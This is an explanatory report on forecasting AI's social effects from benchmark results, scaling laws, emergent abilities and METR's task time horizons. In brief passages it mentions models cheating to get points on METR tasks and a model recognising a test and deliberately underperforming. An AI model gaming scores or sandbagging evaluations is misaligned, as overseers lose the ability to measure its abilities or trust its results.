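# Forecasting AI's Social Effects from Current Capability Evaluations and Trend Extrapolation

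## What must hold for a test of today's AI to tell us about tomorrow's society?

Forecasting the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how AI will change outcomes such as employment, learning or health. Forecasters usually start from test results for current AI models, extend the trend, and infer what will happen in places such as offices or classrooms. AI models, the computer programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images or actions on request.

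### Tests and scores

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The correct answer, used as the reference, is 4. A second model compares the tested model's reply with the reference answer and returns yes or no. The procedure runs six times for each question.

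The score then depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a model gets the mugs right on five tries out of six. Under the usual rule, which averages single tries, it scores 83%. A stricter rule measures how often four tries picked at random from the six are all correct. There are 15 ways to pick four tries, and only 5 of them avoid the wrong one, so the same six replies score 33%. Under the strictest rule in the paper, a model must get four tries right on each of four closely related questions. The best five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 85.8% under the strictest rule. These figures don't show how often the models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test.

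A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, is a standard example. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models clustered in the high 80s. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the researchers checked.

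*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures a benchmark's saturation from the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models. It divides that gap by its standard error to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²). The result is near 1 when the benchmark can't distinguish the top five models and near 0 when the gap is large relative to its error. The paper calls saturation high at 0.7 or above, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 reached that level.

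That count is less certain than it looks. To stop very large tests from dominating, the formula treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so 1,000 questions count as about 32 and the estimated error increases. Without that adjustment, the benchmarks keep roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same saturation band. The index can also be high when the leading models are all stuck at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. If a benchmark is well made, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task. The more practical problem for forecasters is that a saturated benchmark has no trend left to extend.

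Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it into the future. This can quickly give impossible results when a measure has a maximum. A straight line through the MMLU scores of 2020 and 2023 passes 100%, the highest possible score, about a year later. Measures without a maximum are attractive partly because they avoid this problem. One example is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes with a stated probability.

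### One examination, three inferences

羊城晚报's *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), a Guangdong newspaper report, describes a June 2026 test of eight AI models on the gaokao, China's national college entrance examination. Each model had the same prompt and one attempt, and two experienced teachers marked the essays and long answers without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 4.8, from the American company Anthropic, and Spark X2, from the Chinese company iFlytek, tied for first place on the physics track with 708 points each. That score would put a pupil among the top scorers whose marks the province does not publish. The best essay lost three points, one of them for its length of 1,228 characters.

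Suppose a reader of this news concludes that AI will change schools. The conclusion needs three inferences:

1. From present models to later ones. The models of a few years from now will do at least what these can do, and probably more.
2. From test performance to performance in use. A model that scores well on examination papers will also explain, tutor or mark well for real pupils and teachers.
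3. From performance in use to a social effect. Good tutoring or marking will alter something about education at large, such as how much pupils learn or how many teachers schools employ.

The step from tested models to later ones is the easiest to take for granted. New models replace old ones quickly. Of the 18 that Kelly and colleagues tested for their November 2026 paper, 16 came out after the team had finished collecting its questions in late July, so the models that took the gaokao in June were soon a generation behind. Later models will very likely pass the exam too, but a pass in one year doesn't show how fast models are improving or which abilities they will gain next. Progress could stall for lack of data, energy or money, or it could suddenly speed up.

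Even the starting point of the trend may be wrong. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set lower bounds on a model's ability but not upper bounds, because a model that fails a task might succeed with better instructions or tools. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw on a security benchmark. When other researchers gave it different supporting tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt. A forecaster who took 5% as the model's ability would have started the trend far too low.

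We can infer how a model will perform in use from its test score only if the score is evidence of the abilities that use requires. A pupil who solves the mechanics problems on a physics paper can usually also follow a related explanation or notice a mistake. A model may solve the same problems without having those other abilities. Psychologists ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this question to AI benchmarks and lists two other properties that matter to forecasters: ecological validity, the relevance of a test to real settings, and predictive validity, how well it predicts later performance. Both bear on external validity, which is how far a result holds outside the conditions in which it was measured.

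This step fails when a test is contaminated, meaning that its questions were in the model's training data and the model has partly memorized the answers. A new gaokao paper every June lowers that risk, but in this case the newspaper pieced the questions together from versions already circulating online. The step also fails when a model's answers depend too much on how the questions are worded. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), thirty-eight models took a graduate economics exam, and adding a red herring to the problems cut the share of correct answers from 55% to 44%. A final-year pupil in Tianjin describes a similar problem in *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua. She says her AI tool sometimes gives wrong steps on unusual physics questions or adapted gaokao questions, so she checks it against textbooks and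 her teachers' explanations. That is one pupil's experience, but a total score of 708 points would hide this kind of failure.

Schools might adopt AI to mark pupils' work, but the evidence on how well it marks is mixed. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, used 32,534 real answers to mock papers for the GCSE, the national exams that pupils in the UK take at 16. The best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. All three researchers work for Medly AI, a company with an interest in the result. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found that agreement depended on the model, the prompt and the institution. Every model they tried was also too generous to the weakest work and too harsh on the strongest, and combining several models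 did not help because they shared this error. Both results can be right, because answers to set exam questions may be easier to mark than undergraduate assignments, and high average agreement can coexist with bad errors at the extremes, where marks determine who fails and who gets a distinction. A good result in one setting is therefore a reason to test AI marking in the next, but only weak evidence that it will work there.

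Tutoring involves a person as well as the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well people did when working with it.

The step from use to social effect can fail because use spreads slowly. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration and training of doctors. Sarma and colleagues note that when American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector lagged adoption by two to four decades. They also give ChatGPT as a counterexample, since it had 100 million users within two months of launch. Diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through organisations and society, can be fast for a chatbot but slow for anything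 that requires a hospital or ministry to reorganise.

The step can fail even where use is already heavy. Xinhua reports that more than 10 million people used one company's AI assistant for choosing universities on a single day in June 2025, but this figure doesn't show whether anyone ended up on a better course. The gaokao also ranks candidates for a limited number of places, so if AI tutoring raised everybody's mark by ten points, the same pupils would get the same places. A teacher in the Xinhua article warns that pupils who copy AI answers finish their homework sooner but accumulate gaps in their knowledge. A more accurate model would not fix this, because it would only give them better answers to copy.

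Schools might change even if AI tutoring isn't useful. Once a model can write a good essay, an essay written at home is poor evidence of what a pupil can do, and schools may return to assessing pupils in examination halls. "AI will change schools" therefore combines several claims, about learning, staffing and assessment, and each needs its own chain of inference. If a chain has three steps, and each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has only a 51% chance.

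### Compared with what?

A social effect of AI is the difference it makes to an outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. The comparison is needed because outcomes also change for other reasons. For example, a district might give its pupils an AI tutor and see the pass rate rise from 70% to 74%. If the rate in similar districts without the tutor rose from 70% to 73% over the same year, the tutor's effect is closer to one point than to four.

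Comparing AI users with non-users at one moment has a different weakness. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports that researchers in Sweden and Hong Kong found lower exam scores among Chinese students who used AI than among those who did not. This gap measures AI's effect only if the two groups would have scored alike without AI, and struggling pupils may be the most likely to use AI for help. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning pupils by chance to use AI or not. Bengio and colleagues use the term "uplift study" for an assessment that compares people with access to an AI model against people with a realistic alternative, such as ordinary internet access. The choice of alternative matters because a pupil without an AI tutor still has a textbook, a search engine and perhaps a private teacher.

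Forecasters face a harder version of the problem because they have to estimate two futures, one with the AI and one without. If the number of children falls, schools will employ fewer teachers whatever happens in AI, so a forecast of fewer teachers will come true even if AI has no effect on teaching jobs.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast has a date, a measurable outcome and a probability. "AI will change schools" cannot turn out false because it sets no deadline. Bengio and colleagues report that experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 75% accuracy by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. A similar forecast about schools might give a 30% chance that, by June 2030, at least half of England's state secondary schools will let AI award marks that count towards a final grade. The result of one such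 forecast is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, but over many forecasts, about three in ten of the events that a good forecaster rates at 30% should happen.

Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms have to replace a broad idea like "human-level AI" with criteria that somebody can verify, and that these narrower criteria are easier to meet, which probably makes the predicted dates earlier. Even specialists' forecasts can depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. The survey is too old to be a guide to current expectations, but 69 years is a large difference between two descriptions that a newspaper might treat as the same event.

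### Present abilities or future ones

Some forecasts describe what would happen if people widely used an existing model. One such forecast is that examination marks would rise if every secondary school in Guangdong gave its pupils the models of June 2026. Forecasts of this kind require no inference about later models, and a school district could test this one in a trial this year. Other forecasts assume abilities that no model yet has. The forecast "By 2032 AI will tutor better than most teachers, and schools will employ fewer of them" requires all three inferences, and a trial of present models would provide only weak evidence about it.

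The assumed abilities can vary widely. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 that they consider plausible, taken from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In the lowest, progress stops after 2025, and AI does some hours-long tasks quickly but unreliably and with much human support. In the next, AI systems are useful assistants. In the third, they complete many professional tasks that would take a person a month. In the highest, they match or surpass people at cognitive work generally. The lowest already looks dated, because Kelly and colleagues' list of 2026 advances includes computer-checked progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The remaining scenarios still differ enough that a school might only have bought better homework software in one and be reconsidering the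 role of teachers in another.

Much of the public argument comes from mixing the two kinds of forecast. A sceptic cites a model's miscounting of coffee mugs to refute a claim about 2032, while an enthusiast cites the models expected in 2032 to argue that a school should sign a contract now. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar confusion between AI researchers and economists. The researchers typically forecast when an ability will first exist, and the economists when the economy will change, so predictions of human-level AI by 2030 and of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both come true.

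Sorting forecasts this way still leaves some disagreements unresolved. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions after agreeing on definitions. Some of that dispute is about how quickly institutions adopt new tools, and a large part is about whether the current way of building AI will keep producing more capable models.

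## Can the performance of today's models predict what later models will do?

Much of the case for expecting more capable models rests on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to the computing power used to train it, its size or the amount of training data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. If it gives the correct token a probability of 50%, its error on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At 90%, the error is about 0.11. The model's loss is its average error on text that was not in the training data.

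### What scaling laws predict

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic formula:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training, which researchers usually count in arithmetic operations. L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot go below, however much computing power is used. A and α are positive numbers that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. In many experiments with language models α is small, so reducing the loss takes large increases in computing power. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times the computing power would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about a fifth, and halving that part would take 1,024 times the computing power.

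On a chart with logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor falls along a straight line, which is easy to extend. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found trends of this kind, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. It did so by fitting the formula to models that had used up to 10,000 times less computing power.

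Such forecasts need more care than the simple formula suggests. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data and concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), developers who had followed the earlier advice had trained their models on too little data. Their own experiments with very small models show that researchers can easily miss a scaling law. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the 2022 formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power grew between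 the models used to fit it and the models it was used to predict.

### Why abilities seemed to appear suddenly

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we would not know what the model could do. The loss is an average over every kind of text, so it can fall because the model gets better at spelling names, even if its arithmetic doesn't improve.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of short sums and multiplications, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then their scores jumped. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10^23. On MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, models trained with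 about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), offered a simpler explanation, that the scoring rule creates the jump. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

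| Accuracy per step | Average correct steps out of ten | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If a question takes ten steps and every step must be right, accuracy per step can improve steadily over several generations of models while the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate this effect. A model with 50% accuracy per step answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it will usually score exactly zero on a test of 100 questions.

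To check this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems. Scores jumped when an answer had to match exactly, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted how many tokens of the same answers were wrong. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under the exact-match rule. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave full marks if the model rated the correct option most likely and no marks otherwise.

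Some jumps in performance remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese test by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. The scores still began to improve only after the loss fell below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks that still show jumps, including translation from French to English. It also objects to Schaeffer and colleagues' definition of a jump, because scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would not count as one.

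Chance may also affect whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. The models' results on longer sums fell into separate clusters, even on a gradual measure of error. Two training runs of the same size can therefore differ in whether the ability appears, and a forecaster with only one model of each size might mistake a chance difference for the effect of crossing a size threshold.

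The metric argument gives forecasters something to measure while scores are still flat, but that may not be enough to predict when scores will rise. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six emergent tasks, the models' error on the correct answers fell while their scores stayed near chance, but the falling error did not show where the scores would jump. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters in practice. For example, a payroll calculation with one wrong step out of ten still produces the wrong wage.

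### How often do test scores follow a trend?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as the loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse, rose and fell, jumped late, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

The trends also depended on the experimental set-up. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them showed different trends there. On a common-sense quiz, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from only two projects and that better methods might make these trends more reliable. The 39% may therefore not hold for other tasks or for much larger models.

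The reliable scaling in the title of the earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), refers to average performance over 17 tasks, and averaging hides the irregularities of individual tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a similar result for BIG-Bench, where overall performance was predictable but performance on individual tasks was not. This is a problem for forecasting social effects, because a school that wants to know whether AI will be able to mark history essays needs a forecast for that task.

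To predict a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities it will give to the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced this problem using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong option 25%, while a larger model gives them 40% and 45%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than the smaller model did.

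On one science benchmark, the probability of the correct answer rose with computing power, at a correlation above 0.75, for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the other options, only 40% of the questions met the same standard. Scoring answers as right or wrong reduced the share further. Gradual scoring, the remedy from the 2023 paper, did not restore the correlation, so it can smooth out a jump without making the score predictable.

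Forecasts improve when they draw on more information than the loss. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in scores, and the largest, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%. They used these factors to fit curves to weaker models and predict how stronger ones would do on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those based on computing power alone. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested the formulas that September on 20 newer models, with good results.

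These formulas predict some of a model's scores from its others. To forecast the performance of a model that does not exist yet, forecasters must first predict those other scores. Within one model family, they rise predictably with computing power, but each family has its own rate, and nobody knows a new family's rate in advance.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to make the forecasts instead of using a fixed formula. Given the first fifth of a training run, it predicted scores on 66 tasks for the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the curve used the true future loss. On models with a new design, the standard curve's error was about four times as large as on familiar ones. Longer forecasts may therefore be less accurate, since developers are likely to change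 their designs over several years.

### Do models with the same error have the same abilities?

Forecasters could infer a model's abilities from its predicted loss if models with the same loss could always do the same things. This is nearly true within one way of training. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained models of several sizes with different methods of stretching limited data, and found that all their benchmark results fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues cites earlier work that reached a similar conclusion for changes in size, design and training settings, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same.

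The rule is unreliable across models from different companies, which do not all use the same data. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 models from six families by their error on ordinary web text and compared this with their ranking on hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

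The researchers then tried a measure closer to the tasks. They fed each model worked solutions written by stronger AI models and recorded how well it predicted each token. They combined these records into a score, using some benchmarks to choose the weights and others to test the result, and the correlation rose to 0.81. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step, which would explain why this measure works better than general error. Measures of this kind also roughly halved the error when the team used early stages of a training run to predict accuracy at up to 18 times the computing power. OpenAI made predictions across a much larger gap, forecasting GPT-4's results on some programming problems from models with up to 1,000 times less computing power, though it left out the 15 hardest problems.

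### What later training changes

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further, for instance on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempts that scored well. The score might come from human judgements or from an automatic check of a mathematical answer.

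Further training weakens the link between computing power and ability. Reinforcement learning uses computing power that a pretraining scaling law doesn't count, and it trains models to succeed at tasks rather than to predict text. Two models that look alike after pretraining can also respond differently to further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared copies of a model that differed in a single pretraining setting. Pretraining loss didn't identify the copy that would do best on reasoning tasks after further training. The copy with the lowest loss, 2.609, did worse than copies with losses of 2.621 and 2.706.

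How much training after pretraining improves a model's performance depends on the task. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On a test of broad knowledge, models fresh from pretraining were already close to the best performance that later training achieved, but on hard mathematics and following instructions they were far below that level.

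Zhang and colleagues therefore asked how well a model with a given amount of pretraining can perform after the best further training. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a "capability boundary", a curve that 98% of models should fall below at any given level of computing power. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. For four of the benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%.

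The mathematics boundary kept rising. One estimate put it at 54% on a set of hard problems for a model pretrained with 10^24 operations, but a forecaster who treated that figure as fixed would have underestimated later models pretrained with the same amount of computing power. The four stable results are limited too, because the periods were mostly three months long and the researchers compared models only within the range of computing power that both periods covered. They were testing whether the same computing power would produce the same ability a few months later, which is easier to predict than what a model trained with much more computing power will do.

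The effect of further training can also depend on a model's size, so results from small models can mislead. Wei and colleagues describe a method of training models to follow instructions that harmed the performance of models with 8 billion or fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and helped only much larger ones. Someone who had tried it on a small model might have given up on it. Other researchers soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design, so the threshold depended on the method and the type of model. But Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how much stronger ones would gain from writing out their reasoning before answering. Forecasters can therefore sometimes predict the effect of a known technique, but they can't use past scores to predict the effect of one that nobody has invented yet.

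### What a failed test shows

Passing a well-made test shows that a model has an ability, unless it was lucky or had memorised the answers, but failing doesn't show that it lacks the ability. In Barnett and Thiergart's security example, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate reached 100% once it had both better tools and several attempts.

Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the evidence is stronger when the test was more likely to reveal that ability. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model can do something, and that a model that can't do it never passes their test. If the test has a 90% chance of revealing the ability when it is present, a failure lowers the testers' estimate from 50% to about 9%. If the test has only a 30% chance, a failure lowers it to about 41%. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have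 drawn out everything a model can do, so they don't know which of these cases they are in. They add that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

A failure by today's largest model is even weaker evidence about the next one. Wei and colleagues give the example of a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance without such a change, after training with roughly eight times as much computing power as the largest GPT-3.

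Even a clear downward trend in performance can reverse. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. But GPT-4 did far better than its predecessors.

### Do weaker forms of an ability come first?

Some companies base their safety policies on the assumption that a weaker form of a dangerous ability will appear before the full ability does. For example, an earlier model should be able to carry out parts of a serious cyberattack before a later one can carry out the whole attack alone, which would give developers time to add safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart cite Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as explicit examples. A school system waiting for reliable AI tutors makes a similar assumption if it expects to see mediocre ones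 first.

The ten-step calculation gives some reason to think that later models' abilities can be predicted. A model that gets 70% of the steps right already has a weaker form of the ability, even though it gets the whole calculation right only about 3% of the time. Testers have to mark the individual steps to detect this weaker ability.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to detect such weaker forms. They gave models part of a worked solution and measured how accuracy rose as they revealed more. One of their tests used school-level mathematics problems and a series of models trained in the same way at different sizes. Without hints, the models scored close to zero until training reached about 10^22 operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 operations upwards scored above 7%. Signs of the ability were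 therefore measurable with about a thousandth of the computing power.

A model might get that far by copying from the hint, so the more important result is that scores with hints predicted scores without them. A forecast using hints and models trained with at most 10^20 operations came within 3 percentage points of the true unaided score, 25.9%, of a model with a thousand times as much computing power. The forecast from an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, including competition mathematics, using hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

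This is good evidence that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly have measurable beginnings. However, it covers only problems with known answers, and the hints require a worked solution. Testers could write one for a standard algebra tutoring task, but not for a kind of cyberattack that nobody has thought of. The main comparison also left out cases in which every model scored zero without hints, so it doesn't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

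Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways the warning could fail. First, the gap between the weaker form and the dangerous one may be too short. If a developer tests a model after every fourfold increase in computing power, a thousandfold gap leaves room for about five tests, while a twofold gap may leave room for none. Second, both forms may arrive together because they share a cause, such as a new training method. More frequent tests would help if the gap is short, but they can't give advance warning if there is no gap.

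## What does the trend in the length of tasks AI can finish show?

Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, a time horizon has no maximum, because tasks can always get longer. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) developed the measure.

METR published its chart of time horizons in March 2025, and many people now cite it as evidence that AI is improving exponentially. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027* called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." But the chart is easy to misread, and METR has changed the tasks behind it twice.

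### How METR builds a time horizon

For the first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, most of them related to software. The shortest 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One is to choose, from four file names, the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 tasks come from the HCAST collection and take between one minute and about 30 hours. For instance, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The other seven are open-ended problems in machine-learning research that should take an expert about eight hours each.

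METR then goes through five steps:

1. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and a scoring program decides whether each attempt succeeded. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
2. It runs each AI model on the same tasks, with software that lets the model use tools such as a command line. The current procedure has six runs per task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model got the points by cheating.
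3. It fits a curve for each model that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the point where the curve crosses 80%.
5. It plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line to their logarithms. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

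The curve in step 3 has this formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is a positive number that sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon and that value of β would have these chances of success:

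| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 5 hours | 20% |

METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date. Release dates are used only in step 5, so the method does not force the horizons to grow exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) make this point in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an otherwise critical re-analysis.

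The curve used to estimate a horizon is chosen for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compared the result with that from a differently shaped curve. Both curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper concludes that a horizon summarises a model's success on one benchmark, relative to one group of people, and is not a universal constant of the model.

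### What a two-hour horizon means

METR posts new measurements on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also lists common misreadings. The most common is probably that a model with a two-hour horizon can work on its own for two hours. The two hours measure how difficult a task is. When AI models succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

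A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across many models. When a model tried a task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Retrying therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time, but GPT-5 would still have failed on about a third of the tasks in that 90-minute to three-hour range.

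The people in the comparison are skilled but new to the job. METR likens them to a new hire or freelance contractor who has the instructions but doesn't know the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did. If that ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take an experienced insider 7 to 24 minutes.

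A long horizon on these tasks also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the tasks people get paid for. It also says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. The first paper found that models do worse on "messier" tasks, though their performance on these was improving at a similar rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real work are far shorter.

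Task length also has to refer to a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR has in mind tasks like debugging a complicated program, where each fix exposes a new problem.

Some uses need much more than 50% or 80% reliability. Taken literally, the curve in the table gives a 99% horizon of less than 20 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons. That is plausible given how closely those two trends agree, but nobody has measured it.

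### From an hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, the best model in the study was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and growth already seemed to be speeding up. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

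By then the models were nearing the limit of what the original tasks could measure. Most of those tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* therefore added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

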